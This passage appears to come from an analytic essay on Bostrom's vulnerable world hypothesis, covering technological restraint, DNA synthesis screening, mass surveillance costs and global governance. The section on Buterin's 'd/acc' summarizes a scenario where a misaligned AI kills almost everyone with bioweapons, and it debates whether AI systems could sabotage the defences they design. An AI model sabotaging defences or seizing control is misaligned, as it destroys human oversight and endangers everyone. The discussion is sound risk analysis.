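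A numerical example shows how much these changes matter. Suppose an urn has 100,000 balls, of which 100 are black. Ninety of the black balls feel rough, and so do 5 per cent of the others. A civilization that refuses all rough balls gives up about one ball in 20, and its chance of drawing a black ball falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. Fewer than one in 50 of the balls it refuses is black, so many inventors will complain that it is banning harmless work. If a tenth of the prospectors ignore texture, they will draw slightly more black balls than the other nine tenths combined.

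### How much of the objection survives

These replies answer the charge that Bostrom thinks nobody can influence technology, but only partly answer the charge that he moves too quickly from invention to policing. He rejects a halt to all invention as unrealistic, but hardly anyone proposes one. The serious alternative to mass surveillance is to ban a few dangerous lines of research, and he never compares the two in detail.

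A research ban needs enforcement too, but that might mean inspecting a few hundred laboratories instead of eight billion people, which would be much less frightening to anyone worried about tyranny. A ban can work only if somebody recognizes the danger early, while the research still needs a laboratory. If nobody can foresee which inventions are dangerous, Bostrom's original urn metaphor is accurate and the objection fails.

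The objection is weakest where states badly want the technology. Making rival powers give up a decisive weapon, and checking that they have, would take effective global governance. The world would therefore have to leave the semi-anarchic default condition to avoid the dangerous invention, which Bostrom says it would have to do anyway.

### Forgetting how to make a bomb

"We can invent but we cannot un-invent," Bostrom writes. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi had argued the opposite about nuclear weapons, saying that people could lose the practical skills needed to build them.

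Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, or practical skill, the need for which also makes bioweapons hard to produce. They contrast it with explicit knowledge, which they define, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, as knowledge that can be put into words or symbols and stored in a document or computer file. A single surviving library could preserve bomb-making if it depended only on explicit knowledge, but if it also depends on tacit knowledge, it may die out when the designers retire without training successors.

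Britain's experience is some evidence for this. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet after Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, it didn't test one until October 1952. An American case is even clearer. In the 2000s, engineers tried to restart production of a secret warhead material called Fogbank, which the United States had last made in 1989. They had few records, and most of the people who knew the process had left. Their first batches didn't work properly. Eventually they found that the material needed an impurity that the old process had left in it and that their cleaner modern ingredients lacked.

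Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in the 1960s that provides evidence for the other side. The Livermore laboratory in California wanted to know whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon from unclassified information, so it hired three young physicists who knew nothing about such weapons. They succeeded in designing one, but they didn't have to build it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what else a country needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, test sites and institutions that can manage a huge project.

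It would probably be impossible to erase the idea of the bomb, but quite possible to lose the ability to make one quickly. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a similar view from Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official. He grants that the knowledge may never disappear, but says it can be "terribly hard to re-learn" after a long absence. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, therefore treats disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings. On this view, un-invention is a matter of degree, best measured by how long rebuilding would take. For example, if a state would need five years to rebuild and inspectors would notice within one, other countries would have at least four years to respond.

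Bostrom's sentence is therefore too strong for technologies that need large organizations. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enriching uranium became harder, though he doubts that anyone can make this happen. His sentence seems right for a Type-1 black ball. "Easy nukes" would need hardly any tacit knowledge that people could forget, and anyone could copy the recipe.

### When people have held back

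Many feasible technologies have never come into wide use, often because hardly anyone wanted them. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* gives two examples. Edward Teller wanted to use hydrogen bombs to dig seaports, and Freeman Dyson spent years on Project Orion, a proposed spaceship propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. Neither idea had to be forgotten to go unused. These examples count against the claim that people build everything they can, but they are poor evidence of restraint. An unattractive technology can also come back if circumstances change. The United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, when ballistic missiles looked better. Russia later developed one to get past American missile defences, and announced a successful long-range test in October 2025.

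Bostrom's critics would have a stronger argument with an example of people everywhere holding back for a long time from something they had strong reasons to want.

Cremer and Kemp offer weather modification as an example of a technology whose development was restrained. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such methods, and Cremer and Kemp think it curtailed further research. The ban has lasted, but states probably gave up little by accepting it, because nobody could show that cloud seeding was a very effective weapon. The convention also allows peaceful uses, and China runs a large rainmaking programme today.

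Human cloning faces more obstacles. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and in 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method. Dozens of countries and a Council of Europe treaty in force since 2001 ban human cloning, but no binding treaty covers the whole world. Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. This restraint is nearly global and has lasted almost 30 years. But few people want a cloned child, and the method fails so often that trying to make one would be cruel.

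Gene editing shows how fragile such restraint can be. Scientists widely agreed that it was too early to edit embryos that would become children. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that he had done so and that twin girls had been born. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm held almost everywhere else and has largely held since. That level of compliance is quite good for medical ethics, but not nearly good enough for a technology that could kill a billion people the first time someone used it.

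States have also given up weapons. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and did not want to encourage an alternative that poorer countries could afford. Most countries then joined a treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as its border wars were ending and the Soviet threat was fading. It gave up real power by doing so, but it kept the enriched uranium, and no other nuclear state followed its example.

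The research group AI Impacts calls cases in which people pass up a valuable technology "resisted technological temptations". One case it has studied is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. In 2020 tens of thousands of people offered to take part in such trials for COVID-19, which might have shown sooner whether a vaccine worked, but no country relied on one to approve the first vaccines. Around the end of that year the disease was killing more than 10,000 people a day, so even a short delay could have meant many more deaths, though how much time the trials would have saved is uncertain.

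This may be the best evidence against the claim that competition always overcomes restraint. Regulators in many countries held back from something valuable, though no treaty or world government required it. But they only had to hold back for about a year, and a country that went ahead would have helped the others, whereas a state that secretly built a decisive weapon would threaten them.

None of these cases of restraint was at once global, lasting and a sacrifice for those involved. This is weaker evidence against the possibility of restraint than it seems, because there is no record of the inventions that people quietly decided not to pursue. Bostrom similarly points out that the most successful attempts at scientific secrecy would leave no public record. People who recognized a black ball would also have a much stronger reason for restraint than in any of these cases, because their survival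 would depend on it.

Restraint would have to prevent every black-ball invention, just as sabotage would have to stop every dangerous AI project.

Mirror bacteria are becoming a test of whether people can choose not to develop a dangerous technology. Few people would profit from making them, so restraint should be fairly easy, and success would not show that it also works in harder cases. But if someone makes them in the next few decades, it will be hard to believe that rival states could forgo a dangerous technology they badly wanted.

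## Partial measures: steering research, restricting access and changing motives

Several remedies would leave policing and world politics roughly as they are. Someone worried about a black ball would probably try them first, because most are cheaper and threaten fewer freedoms than mass surveillance or a world authority. Bostrom recommends many of them but expects each to work for only some vulnerabilities.

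### What a halt would cost

A complete halt to invention would prevent every type of new vulnerability, but Bostrom dismisses it as unrealistic and disastrous. In a note, he describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", under which the world is constantly losing so much value that even a temporary halt would be a disaster. People die of old age who might have lived far longer with better technology, others suffer from things it could relieve, and every year brings some risk of a natural catastrophe that a more advanced civilization could prevent. He adds stranger possibilities, such as using unknown physics to create new universes full of happy inhabitants.

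About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced technology could prevent 40 million of those deaths, and a one-year halt in development would delay that technology by a year. Counting only deaths, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of devastation (1.2 billion deaths) by more than about 3.3 percentage points. A 30-year halt would lead to as many deaths as devastation would.

Banning one dangerous line of research usually means giving up much less, because medicine can advance without it. Bostrom would discourage work on laser isotope separation, which might let people enrich uranium with less energy or in a smaller plant, and he doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for this risk. He would also avoid forms of geoengineering that let one person drastically change the climate. He questions amateur genetic engineering too, because its benefits so far seem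 minor to him, such as house plants that glow in the dark.

### Protection before danger

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002, requires people to know which technologies are protective. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues made the idea more precise by distinguishing three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology less likely to cause harm, a defensive technology limits the harm, and a substitute provides similar benefits with less risk.

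Better ways to check how an AI system will behave might prevent a Type-0 accident. Vaccines defend against some Type-1 attacks, and cheap solar power helps with Type-2b by removing the incentive to burn coal. Type-2a is harder to address this way, because a defence can make attacking more tempting. A missile shield that could stop only 50 warheads would be nearly useless against a thousand, but if its owner struck first, it might stop all the warheads that survived. The owner would then have less reason to fear retaliation.

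Speeding up a defence is useful even if the dangerous technology arrives first. But Bostrom concedes that this strategy can't solve the problem alone if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

### A map of the urn

Steering research also requires some idea of what it could produce. Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows which inventions a player needs before others become available. People could then find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He would build on "exploratory engineering", which studies techniques that known physics allows but nobody can use yet.

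Critics may reply that there is far too much to map, and that an invention nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge. Ćirković answers that experts have often been wrong to call something impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no flying machine would get from New York to Paris. But these mistakes also weaken the case for the map, because they show how badly even experts foresee technology.

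A *good* map might be dangerous. Nielsen compares some technologies to the demons in folk stories that people can summon by saying their names. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that a crude nuclear weapon would be simple to make for someone who already had the material, but deliberately left out details. A physicist who read the interview later worked out a design. Nielsen admits that such puzzles attract him too.

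A map could therefore help people avoid a Type-0 accident, but it could also give Type-1 attackers ideas and show rival governments what to race for. A rough map would be safer and might be enough. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, for example, told their colleagues what to avoid without explaining how to make it.

### Armour for the sheep

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence and don't depend on a central authority. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applied it to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons.

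Buterin estimated that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, promptly telling infected people to stay at home by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these measures would cut spread by a factor of 18, which he thought would stop even measles. That would be only just enough, because someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

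The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment. If only half of transmission happens in places with better air, the factor for air falls from 4 to 1.6 and the total falls to about 7. Measles would still spread, but a disease as contagious as the original strain of COVID-19 would not.

Buterin wants defence to rely more on protecting potential victims ("armor the sheep") and less on finding every attacker ("hunt down all the wolves"). He complains that discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could protect everyone. A powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack.

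Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that armour is better when it is feasible, but argued that societies catch murderers because they can't give everyone body armour that would make murder impossible. He and others added that the best AI systems in the scenario are all on the same side, so the systems that design the defences could make those defences fail. The researcher Tom Davidson was more hopeful and suggested that a company could ask human experts and its AI separately for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and become suspicious if the AI left out a very good one. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the omission meant.

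The objection about sabotage matters much less for human Type-1 attackers, since a terrorist usually can't make everyone else's air filters fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, raised an objection that applies to both cases. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions encouraged by AI. He added that even COVID-19 had not led governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest massively in defences.

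### When both sides spend more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, attackers may gain at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss. If each side finds 10 per cent, attackers have nine usable flaws on average. If each finds 50 per cent, they have 25. At 90 per cent the average falls back to nine, and at 99 per cent it is about one.

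Buterin expects software to reach the safe end of this curve, with developers using AI to find every serious flaw before release. But the world has to get through the middle of the curve first. Also, one remaining flaw may be tolerable if it lets a criminal steal money, but not if it lets him kill a billion people.

Somebody also has to pay for defence. Nielsen argues that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, and that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved this problem. If an air filter costs a landlord $100 and is worth $30 to his tenants and $200 to the people they might infect, he won't buy it without a subsidy.

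Nielsen suggests taxing technologies that harm others, perhaps with an "AI danger tax". For catastrophic risks, a government would have to collect the tax in advance, because no company could pay for the damage afterwards. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a $100 trillion loss would justify a tax of $1 trillion a year, although the companies would dispute the probability estimate.

### Keeping secrets

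Secrecy can delay a Type-1 danger or keep a decisive weapon from a rival state for a while. It does nothing about Type-2b dangers, where everyone already knows how to do the damage. It can make Type-0 risks worse, because scientists who haven't heard that an experiment is dangerous may repeat it.

Bostrom notes that governments designed most secrecy laws to protect military and intelligence secrets, not to control the spread of scientific ideas. A 1951 American law lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, but it doesn't apply to inventors who never seek a patent. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since any information about how to design or make them is automatically secret in the United States until the government declassifies it. In the 1970s and 1980s, American agencies tried and failed to stop people from publishing and using strong encryption.

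Scientists' attempts to censor themselves have rarely worked well. The debate over whether journals should publish certain bird flu experiments may have drawn more attention to the results than publication alone would have. If one journal rejects a paper, the researcher can also submit it to another or post it online.

Even perfect secrecy doesn't prevent rediscovery. If 20 other teams each have a 1 per cent chance per year of making the same discovery, there is an even chance one will do so within about three and a half years. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. That seems fair, although three years might be long enough to prepare a vaccine.

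### Controlling access: synthetic DNA

Restricting materials and equipment helps mainly with Type-1 vulnerabilities, and it fails if the ingredients are everywhere, like the glass and metal in the "easy nukes" scenario. Restrictions are more workable in biology for now, because many projects need custom-made DNA, which laboratories often order from specialized companies. Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service than let anybody buy a machine that makes it.

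The supplier screens an order by checking whether the sequence resembles DNA from a dangerous pathogen or a toxin gene, and by verifying who the customer is.

The US government first recommended screening in 2010, as a voluntary practice. It later made screening a condition of federal research funding, but President Trump countermanded that rule in 2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A replacement followed on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules:

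- Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
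- Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports other worries among American experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules apply only to new machines and that there are other ways to modify DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress but wasn't sure the agency responsible for testing would get enough money.

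Attackers might also use AI to design sequences that screening doesn't detect. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind method for watermarking AI-designed proteins, which could help suppliers decide which orders to trust. But the method doesn't help if the designer uses a tool that doesn't add a watermark.

A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA companies that already screen have a financial reason to support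 a mandate, because they compete with companies that save money by not screening.

Britain published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2024. In January, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted that the European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. The proposal will not be binding until the European Parliament and national governments approve it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

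Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine tenths of those caught a dangerous order, a randomly chosen supplier would still have a 28 per cent chance of missing it. They therefore also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax, so that anyone who guesses wrong risks being reported to the police.

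By the same reasoning as for halving the apocalyptic residual, cutting an attacker's chance of success from 100 to 28 per cent would remove about 18 per cent of the risk from black balls that require ordered DNA, which is a good return on a cheap measure. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British estimate that each £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits, though any such figure depends on a guess about how many attacks screening prevents.

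### Changing motives

Laboratories can also vet their employees. Bostrom thinks this could noticeably lower the risk in the first few years after a dangerous discovery, when only specialists in one kind of laboratory can use it. American institutions already have to assess employees who will handle dangerous pathogens, but people they reject can look for a country with laxer rules.

Changing what people want is much less promising for Type-1 vulnerabilities, because if one attacker is enough, the number of would-be attackers has to fall to zero. Ćirković proposes deradicalizing people whom totalitarianism has driven to hate humanity. He suspects that those who opposed a totalitarian government have an underlying moral sense that would make them easier to win back. But such a programme can only help people whom somebody has identified.

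Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities, since the motives of two or three governments may decide the outcome. Bostrom says that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Enemies can become close allies, as France and Germany have since fighting three major wars between 1870 and 1945. But goodwill has to last as long as the vulnerability does. If each of two governments has a 10 per cent chance per decade of turning hostile, the chance that both stay friendly for a century is only 12 per cent.

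Greater altruism would prevent devastation in few cases of Type-2b vulnerability, and anyone who tried to spread it would have to compete with advertisers, religions and political movements.

### Buying time repeatedly

Bostrom suggests that people who want to protect civilization might start with partial measures, including closer oversight of laboratories, a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, and more work on air filters and outbreak monitoring. But he warns that such measures protect against only "special subsets of scenarios" and that the protection "might be temporary". DNA screening would do nothing about a cheap bomb, for example, and it would stop working against biological attacks if people learned to make what they needed from ordinary supplies.

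One reply is that temporary protection may be enough if people can keep renewing it. Buterin thinks superintelligent AI would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less dangerous still if it arrived in thirty, because people would have more time to prepare.

Suppose a ban has a 90 per cent chance of holding through each decade, and each decade in which it holds brings a 50 per cent chance of a lasting defence. The defence will then arrive before the ban fails about 82 per cent of the time. If the chance of a defence is only 10 per cent per decade, the figure falls to 47 per cent. If civilization drew five black balls, each with an 82 per cent chance of a defence arriving in time, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

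Buying time is therefore most promising against engineered pandemics, where vaccines and clean air already work to some extent, and least promising against something like easy nukes, where nobody knows what a defence would look like.

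## Surveillance and global governance as general remedies

Every partial measure fails against some black ball, so Bostrom asks what could protect civilization from one that nobody foresaw. His answer is to close two gaps in the semi-anarchic default condition through extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to make countries cooperate even when they strongly prefer not to.

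### Which remedy works against which type

The table mostly follows Bostrom's judgements.

| Remedy | Type-0 | Type-1 | Type-2a | Type-2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding dangerous research | Only if somebody suspects the danger | Buys time | Hard, because rivals want the technology | Partly |
| Changing motives | No | Hardly at all | Yes, if the few governments involved become friendly | In a narrow range of cases |
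| Secrecy and restricted access | No, and secrecy can backfire | For a while | For a while | No |
| More caution by one actor | Only if others follow | No | Little | No |
| Preventive policing | Little | Yes, if every state does it | Unclear, and it may make things worse | Mainly for fast-growing harms, such as the runaway mob |
| Global governance | Partly | Needed if some states refuse to police | Yes | Yes, with ordinary law enforcement |

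Some dangers need both surveillance and global governance. If anyone could make a virus that kills billions, police would have to catch the people making it, and a global authority would have to deal with countries that didn't want to police them.

Surveillance and global governance are weakest against type-0 vulnerabilities. By definition, the people responsible would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, so a world government might run the fatal experiment itself. It could demand better safety reviews and keep careless laboratories from following cautious ones, but it couldn't find a flaw that nobody had thought of. Bostrom claims only that the two remedies together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". He adds in a note that leaders with great powers of surveillance might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

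Cheap vaccines or good masks could also stop an engineered virus without surveillance. The virus would then no longer count as a black ball, but a government would still have to choose whether to spend its money on vaccines or surveillance.

### The High-tech Panopticon

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the original panopticon in the eighteenth century as a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software interprets what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

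People may remove the tag only in places that have enough sensors of their own, including most rooms and cars. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other software and other people watch the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of everything such a system could do.

Whether surveillance would work depends on the weapon. The preparations need to be visible to the cameras and distinguishable from innocent activity, and police need enough time to arrive. Encryption would be much less of an obstacle, because the tag would record whatever its wearer typed or read. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could plausibly stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range. That may be right for bombs, but it seems optimistic for biology, where growing a dangerous virus can involve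 the same equipment and movements as developing a vaccine.

### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For 8.2 billion people, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* uses an International Monetary Fund projection of $123.6 trillion for world GDP in 2026, which makes the share 0.93 per cent.

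World GDP is larger in purchasing-power terms, which allow for lower prices in poorer countries. Statistics Times' *World GDP* (2024) put the 2024 total at $110 trillion in ordinary dollars and $195 trillion in purchasing-power terms. The same bill would have been just over 1 per cent of the first figure and 0.6 per cent of the second. Bostrom's claim now holds on either measure, though it only recently became true in ordinary dollars. Ordinary dollars better reflect the price of cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing power better reflects the wages of local officers.

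The cost as a share of GDP varies widely around the average. In the United States, $140 is about 0.15 per cent of GDP per person, but in a country that produces $1,000 per person it is 14 per cent, so rich countries would have to pay for much of the system.

The $140 figure is also a condition rather than an estimate. If each tag raised one alert a week and an officer needed ten minutes to handle each one, the system would need about 39 million officers. At $20,000 a year each, their wages alone would use more than two thirds of the money. With one alert a year per person, 760,000 officers would be enough. The cost therefore depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms.

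Bostrom thinks the system might save money at that price, because it would prevent so much ordinary crime. In any case, the world could probably afford it. He calculates that governments spent well over $10 trillion, in 2018 dollars, on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, which would pay for almost nine years of the Panopticon.

### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

Without universal monitoring, a frightened government might lock people up on weak evidence. Bostrom thinks that after bombs destroyed a few major cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

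If one person in a million is a plotter, there are 8,200 plotters among 8.2 billion people. Imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter would put 820,000 innocent people in prison, equal to about 7 per cent of the world's current prison population. To stay within that ratio, the authorities could wrongly identify at most one innocent person in 10,000. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which would be respectable for a medical test, would imprison 82 million innocent people, or 10,000 for every plotter.

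Even an error rate of one in ten thousand is tolerable only if the authorities judge each person once. If they judged everyone again each year, and the mistakes fell at random, they would wrongly imprison about one person in 200 within 50 years. If they judged everyone daily, they would jail 820,000 innocent people worldwide every day.

They would also have to miss almost nobody. If they caught 99 per cent of the plotters, 82 would remain free. Eighty-two ruined cities would be horrifying but would probably kill fewer than 1.2 billion people. If each plotter could release a virus that kills billions, one would be enough. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching all 8,200, they could have no more than about a one in 800,000 chance of missing any particular plotter. Lowering the standard of evidence would catch more plotters but also jail more innocent people, so it is hard to meet both requirements.

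Bostrom suggests some milder policies, such as making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags, or keeping people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment. Governments might also send each suspicious recording, with identities removed, to 100 random citizens, and involve the police only if at least ten thought it deserved a closer look. If each citizen had a 2 per cent chance of finding an innocent recording suspicious, the police would see about one in 29,000 of the innocent recordings sent to juries. At 5 per cent, they would see about one in 35. Such a jury could work well for recordings of ordinary life but badly for recordings of chemists, whose work probably looks alarming to many people who don't understand it.

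### Making states take part

Policing can stabilize the world against a cheap and deadly virus only if every country does it. Suppose each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a 99.9 per cent chance per year of stopping every attack prepared on its territory. The chance that all would succeed that year would be 82 per cent. If each country's chance were 99 per cent, the chance that all would succeed would be only 14 per cent.

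Bostrom therefore considers it unacceptable in this scenario for even one state to hold out. Even if the state refused because its constitution protects privacy, and was admirable in other ways, he would call it a "delinquent" member of the international community. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The comparison follows from the assumption that one attack could kill billions. In any milder situation, most people would think the state was behaving well by following its constitution.

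If a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker, a world authority could order all countries to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send in inspectors with as much access as they needed. The inspectors would have to be better than any that exist now, because ten hidden warheads, which hardly matter when rivals have thousands, could make their owner supreme in a disarmed world. Bostrom mentions that the authority might keep its own nuclear arsenal to deal with countries that cheat. Control of the authority would then be more valuable than any other political position.

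The authority's powers could be narrow. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop races to build weapons of mass destruction, regulate potential black balls and manage the worst problems of the global commons, but the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) provides no reason for it to control anything else.

Global governance also wouldn't have to take the form of a world government. Bostrom says that, as far as the VWH is concerned, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency, though he isn't recommending this. Becoming that dominant could be very dangerous. Governments that saw a rival approaching such dominance would have a strong reason to attack before it succeeded, so trying to remedy a Type-2a vulnerability this way could first create one.

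### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that waiting until a black ball appears would leave enough time to establish global governance and surveillance. Diplomats have to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The great powers have known about the danger of nuclear war since 1945 and have only partly disarmed. A reliable surveillance system would also take many years to build.

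The warning might be much shorter than that. In Bostrom's example, a leading laboratory publishes a paper, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. Governments would have hours or days to respond, and they might not be able to explain the danger to the public without spreading the instructions.

If a surveillance system takes ten years to build, and attackers have a 10 per cent chance each year of devastating civilization in the meantime, civilization has a 35 per cent chance of lasting until the system is ready. If attackers instead succeed once a year on average, that chance is about one in 22,000.

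Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it creates a risk even if nobody intends to switch the rest on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and could "prove too potent a tool of control" if the wrong people took over.

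Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by making a cruder one unnecessary after a disaster. This argument has some force, since the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, only 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a panicking government can also take over an existing system much faster than it could build one. Whether preparation reduces the danger probably depends on how long a determined government would need to remove the safeguards.

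### Huemer's blank option

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, came to similar conclusions in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) despite his strong libertarian sympathies. Until recently, he hadn't thought there were any very strong arguments against libertarianism. He admits that he chose the title to attract clicks. He uses "tyranny" to mean a very intrusive state, and sees no interesting argument for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government.

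He argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that almost anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything easily and cheaply. People are so diverse that at least one in eight billion will think this is a good idea.

Huemer lists four responses. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, but there may be too many of them, and people may not recognize them all in time. People could build defences, but he thinks attacking is usually cheaper. When the Soviet Union considered a missile defence, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara answered that the United States would build more missiles. The third response is to monitor everyone all the time, "especially" government officials. He labels the fourth "A better alternative" and asks readers to fill it in.

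One commenter pointed out that states themselves have been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said that this doesn't explain how to stop crazy individuals. When someone suggested better moral education, he replied that culture already teaches people not to murder, which makes murder rare but not rare enough. He also thought humanity was much closer to being able to destroy a planet than to settling another one. According to a comment on *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*, he said in a 2021 interview that the vulnerable world hypothesis was the strongest argument for keeping the state.

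The weakest step in Huemer's argument is the extrapolation. Technology has become more powerful overall, but nobody has shown that the damage one person can do has risen steadily. Defence also sometimes wins. The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost only about $300 million, though no enemy was redesigning the virus at the time. Still, the argument is hard to dismiss, partly because Huemer clearly wishes it were wrong.

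### Danger from the protectors

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks a global surveillance state would probably make catastrophe more likely. Governments have caused far more deaths than lone attackers have, often by killing or starving their own citizens. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth to a quarter of Cambodia's people. A world government that caused the deaths of the same share of humanity would exceed Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold, even without a black ball.

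Tabarrok expects a world state to crush dissent, blame unpopular groups for its failures, and hold back inventions that threaten its control. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself, beginning with AI and nuclear weapons. And a government with the power to solve a problem may still not use it. Most governments could end wasteful farm subsidies but keep them because the farmers who benefit are well organized.

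A defender could reply that Bostrom asks for *effective* governance, which excludes a murderous or negligent government. This reply defends the argument but has little practical use, because nobody knows how to create effective governments without risking bad ones. Huemer gives a better reply. If any angry person could kill billions, some protection would be necessary, and a risky state might be better than none. The objection is therefore strongest while VWH remains uncertain, because people would be accepting the danger of tyranny now in return for protection they may never need.

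Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show that people could live differently, as West German television once showed East Germans. If a world government had a 1 per cent chance per decade of becoming a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, the cumulative chance would reach about 5 per cent in 50 years and 39 per cent in 500. The risk would therefore be much smaller if the world needed such a government only until it had a defence, and the government then gave up its power. Keeping national governments for everything outside the world government's narrow remit would also help.

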